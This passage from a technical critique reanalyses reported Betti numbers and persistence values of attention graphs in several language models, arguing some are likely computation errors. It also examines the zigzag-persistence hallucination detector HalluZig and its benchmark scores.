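| Pythia-6.9B | 25.71 → 25.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.1801 → 0.0000 |
| Pythia-12B | 25.73 → 25.73 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.1671 → 0.0000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.43 → 26.43 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.0573 → 0.1620 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.24 → 27.24 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.0310 → 0.1105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.16 → 17.97 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.2381 → 0.1543 |
| BERT-base | 4.48 → 4.33 | 15.40 → 2.79 | 0.0453 → 0.0194 |
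| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 22.68 → 1.69 | 19.69 → 3.11 | 0.0521 → 0.0156 |

A tree or star that connects all the tokens has one component, but the reported value for Pythia is 25.7. That count doesn't support the paper's interpretation that the tokens form a tree-like structure, in line with a star around a reference token.

The simplest explanation is that β0 in the GPT-style models is the number of component bars, and therefore the average number of tokens. An average of about 26 is plausible for sentences of 6 to 50 tokens. The value differs slightly between model families, which tokenize text differently, but in most of these models it is the same in every layer. In Llama-3.2-3B it is constant across layers while the persistence varies between 0.032 and 0.162. A component count at a fixed threshold would be unlikely to stay constant while the bars changed that much.

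Their spectral results support the same conclusion. Algebraic connectivity is computed from a graph's edges and is 0 if the graph has more than one component. At a threshold of 0.001, it averages about 13 in the early layers of Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, so many of those graphs must be connected. The reported β0 values for those layers are 27.24 and 26.11, respectively.

This explanation doesn't cover every reported value. BERT's 4.48 is below the length of the shortest sentence, so it can't be a plain count of bars. Phi-2, another GPT-style model, has a β0 of 0.0 in its first layer, which is impossible for any graph with a vertex. Ruscio and colleagues interpret its later rise to 25.99 as fragmentation, but a missing or failed computation in the first layer seems more likely to me.

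Failures could also explain why the average β0 for Qwen2.5-7B drops from 26.16 to 17.97. If a failed sentence counts as 0, failures in 31 percent of sentences would lower the average by that much without any tokens merging. A statistical table in the same paper gives this model a constant β0 of 26.13 across layers, so at least one of the two sets of values is wrong.

#### Why β1 might be zero

Ripser finds no loops once a sink is joined to every other token. At higher thresholds, short-lived loops are possible given the 30 to 40 percent share that Ruscio and colleagues report for Llama-type models. But if each sentence contributes one graph per layer, an average of 0.00 over 500 sentences allows at most two loops in total.

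A single hub explains the other models even less well. In Qwen2.5, several tokens each receive about 10 to 15 percent of the attention. In the Pythia models, only one to four heads specialize in a particular token, and that token is "the", not the first token. These models still have a β1 of 0.00. The earlier blog analysis of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found loops in some individual heads with the sink still in place.

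An unsymmetrized causal matrix would give zero loops in all of these models, with or without a sink. The reported persistence fits this error better if the diagonal was left unchanged than if it was set to zero, which would give every finite component bar a length of 1, much higher than reported. With the diagonal unchanged, the persistence would reflect self-attention, which could easily be 0.06 or 0.16. This could even account for the BERT result, because many tokens in BERT attend to another token more than to themselves. Their edges would have earlier filtration values than the tokens themselves, and a program that drops bars without positive length would return fewer bars than tokens.

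None of this shows that the error happened. Ruscio and colleagues don't state whether they symmetrized the matrix, and several steps in the argument depend on how the program handled unusual input. Rerunning one Pythia layer with a symmetric matrix and a zero diagonal would show whether the zeros are real.

The persistence values need the same check. With correct input, the average length of a component bar is 1 minus the average edge weight in the maximum spanning tree. If that is what the persistence column measures, Llama's early value of 0.0573 implies an average edge weight of 0.94, which is hard to reconcile with a sink that gets 30 to 40 percent of the attention. The rise to 0.1620 would also mean that the links weaken with depth, whereas Ruscio and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the reference point becomes more significant.

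#### The encoders and the star

Bidirectional attention can produce loops like those reported in BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, and the loops do fall sharply with depth. But they are "remarkably high" only compared with the zeros. If the encoders' sentences also average about 26 tokens, random distances would give at least 33 loop bars on average, since the expected number of bars rises faster than sentence length. The reported 15.40 and 19.69 are well below that. Even if they are counts at one threshold, they don't exceed the random peak of about 20.

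The description of Llama's attention as star-shaped doesn't depend on any of these Betti numbers. In their conference slides, Ruscio and colleagues attribute the "star-like" patterns to the spectral analysis and list the Betti numbers separately. Llama-3.2-3B has high star scores and 120 specialized heads, all of which focus on the first token. This is good evidence of a dominant sink. The case for Pythia is weaker because it has few specialized heads and the tree-like interpretation relies on β1.

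### HalluZig

The vertices in HalluZig are tokens and the graphs are bare, so each layer has E − V + β0 loops. Samaga and colleagues add zigzag persistence, a version of the barcode that allows edges to disappear as well as appear. Between each layer and the next, they insert a graph with the edges of both and use it to match loops across the two layers.

On bare graphs this matching has a simple meaning. Nothing fills a loop, so two cycles are the same only if they consist of exactly the same edges. A loop can survive from one layer to the next only if both layers contain all its edges, and the same is true over any longer run. For any run of consecutive layers,

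number of loop bars that cover the run = (edges present in every layer of the run) − V + (components of the graph formed by those edges)

Suppose a text has 100 tokens and five consecutive layers share 300 edges, which connect all the tokens. Then exactly 201 loop bars cover those five layers. If the layers share only the 99 edges of a tree, no loop bars cover all five. A long-lasting loop in HalluZig is thus a set of edges that stay among the strongest across consecutive layers, and the number of such loops mostly measures how much the layers' edges overlap.

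Samaga and colleagues turn the barcode into a small image and train a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to detect hallucinations. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing gives 50. The last column gives the score of the strongest competing method they list for that model and dataset.

| Dataset | Model | HalluZig | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
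| FAVA (generated Wikipedia abstracts) | Llama-2-7b | 82.1 | 72.3 |
| FAVA | Llama-3-8b | 82.6 | 68.2 |
| RAGTruth (summaries) | Llama-2-7b | 73.4 | 54.2 |
| TruthfulQA (questions) | Llama-3.1-8b | 73.3 | 58.9 |
| NQ-Open (questions) | Llama-3.1-8b | 73.0 | 74.8 |

HalluZig leads clearly on four of the five. However, its main tables report the best run over several random seeds, which somewhat overstates the method's performance. The result also depends on how one summarizes the bars. When Samaga and colleagues replaced the image with a single number, the entropy of the bar lengths, the score on RAGTruth fell to 51.5, about the same as guessing.

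Using only the first 70 percent of the layers gave over 98 percent of the final F1 score, so the signal isn't tied to the last layers. It also isn't tied to one model. Without retraining, a classifier trained on Vicuna-7b beat the attention-based competitor by 3 percent on Llama-3-8b, and one trained on Llama-3-8b beat it by 7 percent on Vicuna-7b.

The signal may not come from loops. The version that analysed each layer separately did worse, but it had no information about which edges the layers share. A fairer baseline would use the number of edges shared across each run of consecutive layers, along with the length of the text. If this baseline matched HalluZig, the useful quantity would be the stability of the strongest links, which can be measured without counting loops.
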